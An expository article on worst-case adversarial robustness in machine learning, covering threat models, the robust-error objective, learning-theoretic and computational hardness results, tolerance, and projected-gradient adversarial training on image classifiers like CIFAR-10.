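# Worst-case robustness in machine learning: why defending against every attack is so costly, and when the set of attacks may be narrowed

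## What it means to defend against the worst case

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email, or "three" or "seven" to a picture of a handwritten digit. In machine learning, a training procedure produces the classifier, or model, by fitting its adjustable numbers, called weights, to labelled examples. The developer then measures the model's clean accuracy, which is the share of test examples, not used in training, that it labels correctly. Clean accuracy predicts later performance well as long as later inputs come from the same source as the test examples. An attacker who chooses the input breaks that condition. Worst-case robustness means that the model still gives the right answer on the most damaging input the attacker could submit.

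Designers of spam filters met this problem early. It drew much wider attention in the 2010s, when researchers found that image classifiers with excellent clean accuracy failed on pictures that people could not tell apart from correctly classified ones. Researchers now call inputs designed to cause a mistake adversarial examples. An attacker may instead corrupt the training data, which researchers call poisoning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a defence against one kind of attack may not protect against the other. The concern here is attacks on a finished model.

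How hard it is to defend against the worst case depends on the attacker. A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and who moves first (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*). The attacker may want one particular error or be content with any error. With white-box access the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights; with black-box access the attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers, perhaps a limited number of times. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can collect the resulting inputs and train on them, but if the defender commits first, the attacker can study the defence and design the attack against it. Researchers usually assume this second kind of attacker, called adaptive, but they don't always test against one. *Towards Safe World Models*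 (2026), a survey of attacks on systems that predict and control their environment, does not count a test of one fixed change against one fixed defence as evidence of robustness to an attacker who knows the defence.

### The objective

Write $U(x)$ for the allowed set: the inputs that an attacker may substitute for an original input $x$. Let $y$ be the correct label of $x$, and let the loss $\ell$ measure how wrong the model $h$ is. The defender then wants to solve

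$$\min_h \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{z \in U(x)} \ell\big(h(z), y\big)\Big].$$

For each randomly drawn example, the attacker replaces $x$ with the member of $U(x)$ that causes the largest loss, and the defender picks the model whose average loss under this attack is lowest. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average is the robust error, which is the share of examples for which the model is wrong on at least one input in the allowed set. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) study this error in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*.

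The maximum goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. From 1939 on, he developed the rule of ranking decisions by their worst outcomes, as if an opponent saw the decision and then chose the state of the world. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) traces its version of the objective to Wald and divides it into an inner problem, attacking a given model, and an outer problem, training a model that withstands the attack.

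Adversarial training works on both problems together by training the model on attack inputs and recomputing those inputs against the current model as it learns. If the objective is near zero, almost no examples have an allowed substitution that works for the attacker.

"Worst case" describes only the attacker's choice within $U(x)$. The formula still averages over examples, as Gilmer and colleagues point out. A model with a robust error of 5% can therefore still be defenceless on one example in twenty, and an attacker who can choose the starting example will choose one of those.

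Robust error is also hard to measure. An attack proves that a bad input exists by finding one, but it may also fail just because it searched poorly. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported. A certified defence avoids this problem with a proof that no input in the allowed set changes a given answer.

### A linear example

The simplest classifier computes a weighted sum of its input features and answers according to the sign. With labels $y = \pm 1$, the margin $m = y(w \cdot x + b)$ is positive when the answer is right, and its size is the distance to a mistake on the model's own scale. Suppose the attacker may move each feature by at most $\varepsilon$. Moving feature $i$ changes the margin by at most $\varepsilon |w_i|$, and the attacker can choose the harmful direction for every feature separately. The worst margin is therefore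 exactly

$$m - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 3,072 features. If every weight has size 0.01, the absolute weights sum to 30.72. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may shift each by 8/255, or about 0.03, the attacker can lower the margin by about 0.96, although each feature contributes only about 0.0003. Random noise of the same size does far less because its effects mostly cancel. If each feature moves up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, the margin typically changes by about 0.017, which is about 55 times smaller. This ratio is the square root of the number of features, so it grows with the size of the input.

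Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, ran this attack on a linear model that told handwritten threes from sevens. The attack raised the model's error from 1.6% to 99% by changing each pixel by a quarter of its range. They also found that training a neural network with random noise, which prepares it for the average case rather than the worst, gave almost no protection. Under attack, the network erred on 89.4% of inputs with no defence, 86.2% or 90.4% after training with one of two kinds of noise, and 17.9% after training on attack inputs.

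In the linear case, the inner maximum has a formula, so training can use the reduced margin directly. Deep networks have no such formula. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly, but later evidence complicates that explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks close to individual inputs and found substantial non-linear behaviour, with more of it along the direction of attack than along random directions. The arithmetic shows how many tiny changes can add up to a large one, but it doesn't settle why deep networks fail.

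### Whether the demand can be met

A claim that worst-case robustness is "possible" can mean that the objective is well defined, that some model meets it, or that a finite amount of data is enough to identify such a model, and one of these can be true while another is false.

The objective is well defined as long as $U(x)$ is non-empty for every input and some technical conditions hold that let the average exist. The main choice is which answer counts as right after the substitution. The objective above requires the model to keep the original label $y$, but one could instead require it to match the true label of the new input $z$. If an attacker adds strokes to a three until it is an eight, the answer "eight" is wrong under the first requirement and right under the second.

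Whether a perfect model exists depends on that choice. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of parity, where the label records whether certain bits of the input add up to an odd number. Flipping one of those bits always changes the true label, so under the original-label version the true rule has a robust error of 100% against an attacker who may flip a single bit. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) adds that a model that always gives the same answer does better, with a robust error of 50% when all inputs are equally likely. Under the true-label version, the true rule always has zero robust error, but the defender needs to know the right labels of inputs that appear nowhere in the training data.

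The results on how much data robust learning needs are more favorable for the original-label version. Learning theorists measure the richness of a family of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Ordinary learning from a finite sample is possible exactly when the VC dimension is finite. Montasser and colleagues proved that a finite VC dimension also suffices for robust learning, whatever the allowed sets, although their method sometimes needed a sample exponential in the VC dimension. The learner must be free to output a model from outside the family, because for some very simple families, picking the member that looks most robust on the training data can fail however large the sample. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) has since shown that, whatever the allowed sets, robust learning needs as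 many examples as ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, in the worst case over data sources. For a particular data source, robust learning can still need many more. Montasser and colleagues cite a pair of bell-shaped clusters for which ordinary learning needs a fixed number of examples and robust learning needs a number that grows with the dimension of the inputs.

Robust learning is much harder in the true-label version. Suppose the true label is either the first bit of the input or the second, and the two bits always agree in the data. Then no sample, however large, can show which rule is correct. An attacker who flips one of the two bits makes the rules disagree, so every learner has a robust error of at least one half under one rule or the other. Gourdeau and colleagues extend the argument to every non-trivial family of rules on strings of bits, for learners that get a sample of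 reasonable size and no information about the data source.

Even the positive result guarantees only a model about as robust as the best one in the family, which may not be very robust. It also doesn't limit the computation needed to find that model, which can be prohibitive.

The allowed set $U(x)$ determines how strict the requirement is. If it contains only $x$, the attacker can't change the input and the objective is ordinary learning. If it contains every possible input and the model must keep the original label, the attacker can turn any example into any other. A model that ever gives two different answers is then wrong on every example in the worst case. Only a model that always gives the same answer can be right at all, and it is right only on examples with that label. A spam filter that meets this standard must deliver every message or block every message. Defining the problem therefore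 requires some limit on the attacker, regardless of how hard the defense is to achieve.

### What the attacker may submit

Which limit to choose is a question about the world. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers into five classes by what they may submit.

| Class of input | What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Alter an input somebody else supplies, so slightly that no person can notice | A stop sign with invisible alterations, meant to fool a self-driving car |
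| Content-preserving change | Alter a supplied input in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing broadcast, cropped or re-filmed to escape a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Submit anything that looks or sounds ordinary to a person | An advertisement that triggers a voice assistant without arousing the listener |
| Content-constrained input | Submit anything that carries a required payload | Spam that still advertises, malware that still runs |
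| Unconstrained input | Submit anything at all | Whatever opens a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

Gilmer and colleagues ask that anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons give at least one convincing real case for it. The most popular rules, assumed in well over fifty papers, did badly on this test. They have the attacker take a random example and change it by a small amount, as measured by a mathematical distance, but Gilmer and colleagues could find no product or service where an attacker would need the change to be undetectable. The stop sign in the table is the most common example in the literature, and they answer that a vandal can knock the sign over.

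Their criticism had some effect. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed later attacks on image classifiers and saw a shift toward non-suspicious and content-constrained inputs. But they judged that the complaint about abstract scenarios was still partly valid.

### What narrowing buys

Narrowing the set of allowed attacks gives the attacker fewer options, so for a given model it can only lower the robust error or leave it unchanged. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, state this for any pair of nested sets. So if a defence appears in published results to do better against a strictly stronger attacker, the stronger attack was badly run.

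Real attackers have not signed up to the defender's set, however. Let $Z$ be the input that the attacker actually submits. Either $Z$ lies inside $U(x)$, in which case a mistake counts toward the robust error, or it lies outside. So

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \;\le\; \text{robust error on } U \;+\; \Pr[Z \notin U(x)].$$

Narrowing the set of attacks lowers the first term of the bound and either raises the second or leaves it unchanged. A defender who reports only the first term therefore leaves out the part of the bound that may have grown.

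A classifier's robustness can depend entirely on which attacks are allowed. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier that kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried that were limited to small pixel changes. Gilmer and colleagues then altered only the background around each digit, without trying to hide the change, and the classifier's accuracy fell to zero although the digits stayed readable. Drawing a single random line across the image also fooled the classifier, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of the model.

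Past attacks don't reliably show how often attackers will step outside the set a defence covers, because the defence changes their incentives. Suppose a company's records show that 2% of attacks fell outside the set it plans to defend against. Those attackers had no reason to leave the set. Once attacks inside it stop working, they will have one, and the 2% may become 50%. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, make the general point that attackers "adapt and evolve". They tested existing defences on kinds of image distortion that the defences had not been trained on and found little protection.

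Dai and colleagues try to bound the damage when the true set of attacks is larger than the assumed one. Their bound depends on how much the model's internal features can vary across the true set, which the defender does not know. They therefore assume that this variation has a fixed relation to the variation across the assumed set. That may be reasonable when the two sets are similar, but it is still an assumption about the attacker.

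### Kinds of limit

The value of a defense therefore depends largely on the reasons for believing that attackers will stay within the limit it assumes. An assumed limit is one that the defender adopts for convenience, without evidence that attackers respect it. The small-distance rule for images began as an assumed limit. Gilmer, Goodfellow and colleagues report that it was intended in the 2014 paper as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate.

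A measured limit rests on observing or testing what attackers manage to do. Such evidence is scarce, and some of it is indirect. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about the access that outsiders have. Only 4.1% described a system open to a white-box attack with altered inputs, while 34.6% described one open to a black-box attack. Of the respondents, 15.6% allowed fewer than 100 queries and 15.5% allowed any number. Only 4.8% allowed 100 to 1,000, the range used by most of the published black-box attacks the paper compares. These figures are practitioners' reports of the access they grant, so they leave out whatever an attacker might steal and don't record how attackers behave.

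An enforced limit is one that the surrounding system imposes on the attacker, such as a cap on queries. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social media site might ban users the first time they upload a prohibited image, which would leave them very few tries at probing the filter. This limit works only if banned users can't easily return, for example by opening a new account in a minute.

Limits on an attacker's computing power often rest on a hardness assumption, the unproved belief that no feasible computation solves a certain problem. Mądry and colleagues compare their approach to modern cryptography, which depends on such beliefs, but they make a weaker assumption, that attackers who follow the model's gradients (the slopes that show which small changes raise the loss) will not do much better than the attack used in training. They restarted that attack from 100,000 random points around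 each of several images and found no input with a markedly higher loss. That evidence does not cover attackers who use other methods. A cryptographic hardness assumption covers every feasible method, and one fast algorithm for the underlying problem would disprove it.

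## Why defending against the whole set costs so much

Defining the problem requires some limit on the attacker. Defenders usually restrict the attacker much more than the definition requires, because defending against even a modest set of allowed attacks can be very demanding.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why attackers can fool every known classifier. A robust model may not exist. One may exist but take too much training data to find. A modest amount of data may be enough, but the computation may be infeasible. Or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet. A defender would respond differently to each. More data helps only if a lack of data is the problem, and if no robust model exists, the defender has to narrow the set of allowed attacks or accept the errors.

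For images, most evidence suggests that a robust model exists. People recognise pictures despite small changes, although they make mistakes too. Fawzi and colleagues (2018) did prove that no classifier can withstand small changes if images are generated by a smooth function of random numbers. But how small these changes are depends on how sharply the function varies, and Bubeck and colleagues suspect that for real images it varies too sharply for the result to matter much. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, cite later evidence from Yang and colleagues that examples with different labels lie well apart in real datasets, so a robust rule should exist. They add that this doesn't mean anyone can learn it.

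### Few examples, many candidates

Bubeck and colleagues argue against a shortage of data with a simple bound. Suppose the defender has a finite list $F$ of candidate models, and at least one has a robust error of at most $\delta$ on each of the two labels. The defender picks the candidate with the lowest robust error on the training examples. With probability at least 2/3, its true robust error is at most $\delta + \delta'$ if the number of training examples per label is at least

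$$n = 4\,\frac{\delta+\delta'}{\delta'^2}\,\ln |F|,$$

where 4 is the constant in their proof.

With $2^{1000}$ candidates, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\delta' = 0.04$, the fraction is $0.05/0.0016 = 31.25$ and $\ln 2^{1000}$ is about 693, so the defender needs roughly 87,000 examples of each label, which is a moderate dataset. The number is so low because a bad candidate's chance of looking good on the sample shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, so the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

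The obvious way to carry out this rule is to test every candidate, but there are $2^{1000}$ of them, or about $10^{301}$. A machine that tested a billion billion models per second would need around $10^{283}$ seconds, while the universe is less than $10^{18}$ seconds old. For some families, an algorithm can find the best member without testing them all, but the bound doesn't provide such an algorithm.

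A neural network has infinitely many settings of its weights, so the bound doesn't apply to it directly. Bubeck and colleagues extend it by grouping together data sources that are nearly alike. If a network with $m$ weights in $\ell$ layers could at least approximately generate the data for each label, the number of examples grows roughly as $m\ell$, with slightly less robustness.

### A task that is easy to learn and hard to learn robustly

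The main theorem of Bubeck and colleagues shows that the computation can be infeasible for learners that work through statistical queries, a model of learning introduced by the computer scientist Michael Kearns. In each query, the learner specifies a function of an input and its label, with values between 0 and 1, and receives the function's average over the data source, to within an error $\tau$. For example, a spam filter's learner could ask what share of all emails are spam and contain the word "free", but it would never see an individual email. A dataset of about $T/\tau^2$ examples is enough to answer $T$ such queries. Most standard training methods fit this model, including stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks.

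Let $d$ be the number of input features, and let the attacker move an input by a limited distance. For any distances $M$ and $\varepsilon$, however large $M$ and however small $\varepsilon$, the theorem provides a classification task with these properties:

- A standard method learns the task in the ordinary sense, with time and data polynomial in $d$.
- A number of examples polynomial in $d$ is enough to identify a model that withstands changes of size $M$.
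- A learner that uses statistical queries needs exponentially many of them to find a model that withstands changes of size $\varepsilon$, even if the error in each answer is exponentially small.

The construction starts with two distributions on the number line, A and B. For both, the average value, the average square, the average cube and so on, up to a high power $m$, match those of the bell curve. But A puts nearly all its weight close to one set of points and B close to another, with gaps of order $1/\sqrt{m}$ between them. On the line, anyone can tell A and B apart by checking which set a number falls near.

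Bubeck and colleagues then hide this difference in a space with many dimensions. They pick $k$ directions at random. Inputs with label 0 follow A along these directions, inputs with label 1 follow B, and both are bell-curve noise along every other direction. Someone who knows the hidden directions can read off the label robustly, because the small gaps combine over the $k$ directions into a distance of order $\sqrt{k/m}$ that the attacker would have to cross. To someone who doesn't know the directions, inputs with either label look like noise. The number of nearly perpendicular choices for the hidden directions is exponential in a power of $d$, and a single query gives information about only a tiny fraction of them. Yet the logarithm of that number is at most of order $d$, so by the bound above, about $d$ examples contain enough information to identify the right choice.

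So far even ordinary learning is hard. The last step makes it easy by adding a feature that equals 0 for label 0 and a small number $\rho$ for label 1. An ordinary learner can threshold this feature at $\rho/2$ and never make a mistake. The threshold still works if an attacker can move the input by less than $\rho/2$, but an attacker who can move it by more than $\rho$ can overwrite the feature and leave the learner with only the hidden directions. In this task, modestly narrowing the allowed set therefore makes an exponentially hard problem trivial.

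### When robustness needs more data

Robust learning can still require more data for particular tasks, such as separating the pair of bell-shaped clusters mentioned earlier. Schmidt and colleagues (2018), whose result Bubeck and colleagues summarise, placed the centres about $\sqrt{d}$ apart in $d$ dimensions. One example is then enough for ordinary learning, but if the attacker may change every feature by a constant amount, the learner needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ examples. For the small colour images with 3,072 features, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. Bubeck and colleagues point out that, by their own bound, on the order of $d$ examples are enough for this problem, so the extra data needed grows at most polynomially with $d$.

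This is consistent with the theorem in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, which compares ordinary and robust learning, each on its own worst data source. For linear classifiers, ordinary learning already needs on the order of $d$ examples on its worst source. The two clusters are an unusually easy source for an ordinary learner, and much of that advantage disappears under attack.

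A model can need exponentially many training examples if it has to match the true label of the altered input rather than keep the original label. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* proves this for monotone conjunctions, which are among the simplest rules. A monotone conjunction outputs "yes" exactly when every bit on some list is 1, as in "approve the loan if the applicant has a job, a bank account and a fixed address".

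Suppose that inputs are random strings of $d$ bits and the attacker may flip up to $\rho$ of them. Consider two possible rules, each of which answers "yes" only when all $\rho$ bits on its list are on, and suppose the two lists share no bits. A random input satisfies a given rule with probability $2^{-\rho}$, so a sample much smaller than $2^\rho$ will probably contain only "no" answers, and the learner can't tell from these which rule is true. The attacker, however, can take almost any input and switch on every bit of the first list. The first rule then answers "yes" and the second "no", so whatever the model answers is wrong under one of them.

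The thesis's general lower bound is also of order $2^\rho$ examples, and it holds for every family of rules that includes the monotone conjunctions. With $\rho = 10$ that is about a thousand examples, and with $\rho = 50$ about $10^{15}$. The number stays polynomial in $d$ only if $\rho$ is at most of order $\log d$. When $\rho$ is that small, a polynomial number of examples is enough for any data source in which nearby inputs have similar probabilities.

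More information about nearby inputs doesn't necessarily help. Even if the learner can request the true label of any input close to a training example, robust learning still requires exponential resources. The thesis does get positive results with a stronger oracle, which compares the model with the true rule on every input the attacker can reach and returns one where they disagree, if any exists. But if the oracle covers a smaller region than the attacker can reach, robust learning without assumptions about the data source is again impossible for many families.

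### Why one model may not be enough

Picking the candidate that looks most robust works for finite lists but not for every infinite family. Montasser and colleagues proved this for the original-label requirement by constructing a family of VC dimension at most 1 in which every rule that picks a member fails.

The construction uses sets of $3m$ inputs. Each model for such a set has $m$ weak inputs, for which the attacker can find a substitution that fools it, and no two models share a fooling substitution. The data source uses $2m$ of the inputs, chosen so that one model has no weak inputs among them. After seeing $m$ of these, the learner can pick a model that is robust on everything it has seen but whose $m$ weak inputs all lie among the $2m$ unseen inputs. Half of the unseen inputs belong to the data source, so on average the attacker can fool the chosen model on about a quarter of the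 source. The family contains such a set for every $m$, so no sample is large enough to rule out this failure.

In this example, a majority vote among any three of the models is always right, because no substitution fools more than one of them. But the vote is a new model that might not belong to the family.

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) turned voting into a general method. The learner draws many random resamples of the training data, trains a model for robustness on each, and takes a majority vote. Each model may be wrong somewhere near most inputs, but at any particular point most of the models are right. The number of examples the method needs grows linearly with the VC dimension. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* uses a similar vote over models trained on random halves of the data.

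These results remove the need for exponentially many examples, but the number of training runs can still be exponential, whereas three are enough for ordinary learning. The number of runs depends on the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of models and inputs. It is the largest number of models for which the inputs produce every possible pattern of answers. For linear classifiers it equals the VC dimension, but in other families of VC dimension $v$ it can be as large as $2^{v+1}-1$, which is about 2.1 million for $v = 20$. Montasser proved that for some families, a learner that calls a robust training procedure fewer times than the dual VC dimension has a robust error above 20% with probability at least one third, however many examples it has.

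### The complexity of training a robust network

The count of training runs assumes a procedure that finds the most robust model for a given set of examples. Adversarial training, which has to run an attack at every step, only approximates this procedure. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) showed how hard the exact version is for ReLU networks, which are neural networks built from additions, multiplications by constants, and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

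| Task | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Does some allowed input change the network's answer? | NP-complete |
| Verification | Do all allowed inputs leave the answer unchanged? | coNP-complete |
| Robust training | Do some permitted weights make the network robust at one given input? | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. If the question is whether an attack on a network exists, a successful attack input is such a proof, since anyone can run the network on it. coNP is the class for which every "no" has a quickly checkable proof. $\Sigma_2^P$ is the class for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer could check quickly if it got instant answers to NP questions. In robust training, the proposed weights are the proof, and checking them means verifying the network. A complete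 problem is at least as hard as every other problem in its class. Most theorists believe that $\Sigma_2^P$ contains problems much harder than any in NP, but nobody has proved it.

The proofs work because a ReLU network can compute any logical formula. To show that attacking is hard, Marro and Lombardi build a network whose answer changes only if the attacker finds an input that makes a given formula true. For training, they put some of the formula's variables into the weights and the others into the input. The defender then has to find weights that work for every input the attacker might choose.

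Marro and Lombardi suggest that this gap helps explain why attackers keep breaking new defences. The theorem alone is weak evidence for that, because it also implies that attacking is hard in the worst case, yet attackers routinely succeed. In their own tests on small image networks, a pool of seven fast attacks overestimated the distance to the nearest misclassified input by only 2% to 5% on average. If worst-case hardness doesn't stop attackers on typical networks, it may not stop defenders either. Marro and Lombardi reply that logic problems of the $\Sigma_2^P$ kind are much harder in practice than those in NP. That is true of logic solvers, but it's only an analogy for networks.

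The gap also depends on when the defence runs. Marro and Lombardi describe a defence that runs an exact attack on each incoming input to check how robust the answer is. Running this defence is NP-hard, while defeating it is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard and requires larger changes to the input than the defence checks for.

Some families of classifiers are robustly learnable in principle, but no computer program can learn them robustly, however much computing it uses. *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner, 2024) shows that this can happen even when a program can learn the family in the ordinary sense. The result concerns infinite sets of inputs and has little bearing on how much computing practical defences need.

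### Tolerance at the edge of the set

One way to ask for less is to relax the standard of comparison. A defender who trains against changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value has no particular reason to prefer that number to 8.8/255. Ashtiani and colleagues observed in 2023 that the usual definition of success still requires the learner to come arbitrarily close to the best possible result for a radius that somebody chose more or less arbitrarily. They proposed tolerance instead. The attacker can move inputs by up to $r$, but the learner only has to do as well as the best model $h$ in the family would do against the slightly larger radius $(1+\gamma)r$:

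$$\text{robust error of the learned model at } r \;\le\; \min_{h}\,\text{robust error of } h \text{ at } (1+\gamma)r \;+\; \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a small allowance for error.

The gap between the radii $r$ and $(1+\gamma)r$ makes smoothing possible, which means predicting by majority vote over the model's outputs at nearby points. If the attacker moves $x$ by at most $r$ to $z$, every point within $\gamma r$ of $z$ is still within $(1+\gamma)r$ of $x$. A model that is right on the whole larger ball is therefore right at all these points, and so is the majority vote. If the model is wrong only in a few tiny pockets, the vote is usually still right. The learner then only has to rule out pockets large enough to change the vote, and it can detect those with a limited number of test points around each example.

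When Ashtiani and colleagues introduced tolerance, the best known bounds without it could be exponential in the VC dimension, while theirs were linear in that dimension. However, the bound for their simpler algorithm included a factor of about $(1+1/\gamma)^{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features, ignoring a constant in the exponent. With 3,072 features and $\gamma = 0.1$, that factor is roughly $10^{3199}$. A more complicated algorithm reduced it to about $d \log(1+1/\gamma)$, or around 7,400.

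Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, then got a similar bound from a much simpler method, at least when some model in the family is perfectly robust at the larger radius. The learner trains one model to be robust at that radius, then gives each input the model's majority answer over the ball of radius $\gamma r$ around that input. The result is a smoothed member of the family, which they call "almost proper". They also proved that leaving the family is sometimes necessary, because for some families of VC dimension 1, no learner that has to output a member can succeed, even with tolerance.

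Tolerance is no longer necessary to avoid needing exponentially many training examples, because Montasser's 2026 bound holds without it and doesn't depend on $\gamma$ or the number of features. Tolerance can still reduce the number of training runs, since the 2025 method needs only one, while the vote may need exponentially many. It also helps when examples arrive one at a time in an order chosen by an adversary, where ordinary learning can fail even for a simple cut-off on a line. For this setting, *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) obtained guarantees based on the VC dimension by comparing the learner with a predictor that has to withstand small changes.

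Tolerance does not make finding a robust model feasible in general. In the hidden-directions task, a model exists that withstands changes of size $M$, and the learner only has to find one that withstands changes of size $\varepsilon$. The learner still needs exponentially many statistical queries, even if the ratio $M/\varepsilon$ is arbitrarily large, which corresponds to a very large $\gamma$.

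### Do these results apply to real data?

One objection is that nobody has to classify inputs with labels hidden in random directions. Bubeck and colleagues accept this. They say that proving a similar result for natural data is the most important open question for their thesis, and note that researchers don't agree on what a natural distribution of images would look like. The objection also applies to Marro and Lombardi, who choose networks that encode logical formulas without asking whether training would produce them. Monotone conjunctions are much less contrived, but real data rarely consists of independent random bits.

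The hardness probably doesn't depend on the statistical query model, so the model's omission of some methods, such as labelling an input by its nearest training example, seems a less serious worry. Bubeck and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the only known problems that were exponentially hard in this model but had a fast algorithm outside it involved systems of linear equations over finite fields. Marro and Lombardi also cite Degwekar and colleagues (2019), who built classification tasks out of cryptography. Reaching 99% robust accuracy on these tasks is as hard as learning parity with noise, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. However, these tasks are just as artificial.

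The theorems show that a defender may know that a robust model exists, that the available data is enough to identify it, and that ordinary training works well on the same task, yet still have no guarantee that anyone can find the robust model in a reasonable time. A method meant to work for every such task must either go beyond statistical queries or fail on some of the tasks. The theorems don't show that recognising photographs is one of the hard tasks.

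On real images, data does seem to be a problem for current methods. Adversarially trained networks are often much less robust on new examples than on their training examples, and longer training can widen the gap. The 2026 results suggest trying a vote over many such networks, but *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* leaves open whether this would help in practice.

We can't tell from the failure of past defences whether training a robust classifier is computationally infeasible or researchers just haven't found the right algorithm, because we would expect the same failures in either case. A fast algorithm that produced robust image classifiers would show that the computation is feasible. To show the opposite, someone would have to prove that the problem is hard for a distribution that researchers accept as a fair model of images, and there is no such distribution yet.

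## Images whose pixels may change only slightly

The most studied way to limit an attacker is to cap the size of the change. For an image classifier, the defender measures how far the submitted image $z$ lies from the original $x$ and allows every $z$ within a radius $\varepsilon$. Researchers mostly use one of two distances, which give the $\ell_\infty$ ball and the $\ell_2$ ball:

$$\max_i |z_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (z_i - x_i)^2} \le \varepsilon.$$

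Here $i$ indexes the image's colour values, which range from 0 to 1. The $\ell_\infty$ ball limits the change to each value separately, so the attacker may change all of them. The $\ell_2$ ball limits the total change, which the attacker may spread across many values or concentrate in a few pixels.

The standard test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as "horse" and "ship". The usual radii are 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.74, well outside the $\ell_2$ ball. But the $\ell_2$ ball allows a single value to change by 0.5, about sixteen times the $\ell_\infty$ limit. Neither ball contains the other, so a defence trained on one has not been trained on some of the attacks in the other.

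Mądry and colleagues wanted a set that captures which images look alike to people. They took the $\ell_\infty$ ball as a natural candidate and left richer notions of similarity to later research. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025), Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues want to replace these balls but acknowledge that they are convenient. The definition is the same for every task, a computer can quickly check whether an image is allowed, and the allowed image nearest to a forbidden one is easy to find. For the $\ell_\infty$ ball, clipping each value to its permitted range is enough to find it.

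The other reason for small balls is that a defender who requires the model to keep the original label needs some assurance that the label is still right after the change. A 3% shift in brightness rarely changes what a picture shows, but large radii don't provide that assurance. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may move every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, yet an earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7.

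### Training against projected gradient steps

Adversarial training needs an attack that is strong enough to be worth training against and fast enough to run on every batch of images. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent. It starts from a random point in the ball and repeats the step

$$z^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(z^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_z\, \ell(h(z^t), y)\big)\Big).$$

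The attack moves every colour value by $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, according to the gradient $\nabla_z \ell$, and $\Pi$ clips the result back into the ball. If a value is originally 100 on the 0–255 scale, with a radius of 8 and steps of 2, the attack may begin at 103, move to 105 and 107, and then step to 109, which $\Pi$ clips to 108. The value can also reverse direction, because the attack recomputes the gradient at each new image.

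After a fixed number of attack steps, the training procedure updates the weights as if the attacked image were an ordinary training example. This treats the attack as fixed, although different weights would have led to a different attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the loss under attack still fell steadily during training.

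Robustness depended heavily on the strength of the attack used in training. At large radii, networks trained against a single big step learned to handle only the narrow range of images that step produces, and had no resistance to an attack that repeats the step. Network size also mattered, because small networks trained against the strong attack assigned every image to the same class, even though they could learn the task well without an attacker.

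On CIFAR-10, a widened network reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. When Mądry and colleagues instead trained the network against a seven-step attack, its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack with full access to the weights. They called this far from satisfactory, but expected larger networks to do better.

### What the inner attack costs

Later work on CIFAR-10 usually takes ten attack steps per training step. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the arithmetic and found that this takes nine times as much computation as ordinary training. The factor would be eleven, ten for the attack and one for the update, if each attack step took as much computation as an ordinary training step.

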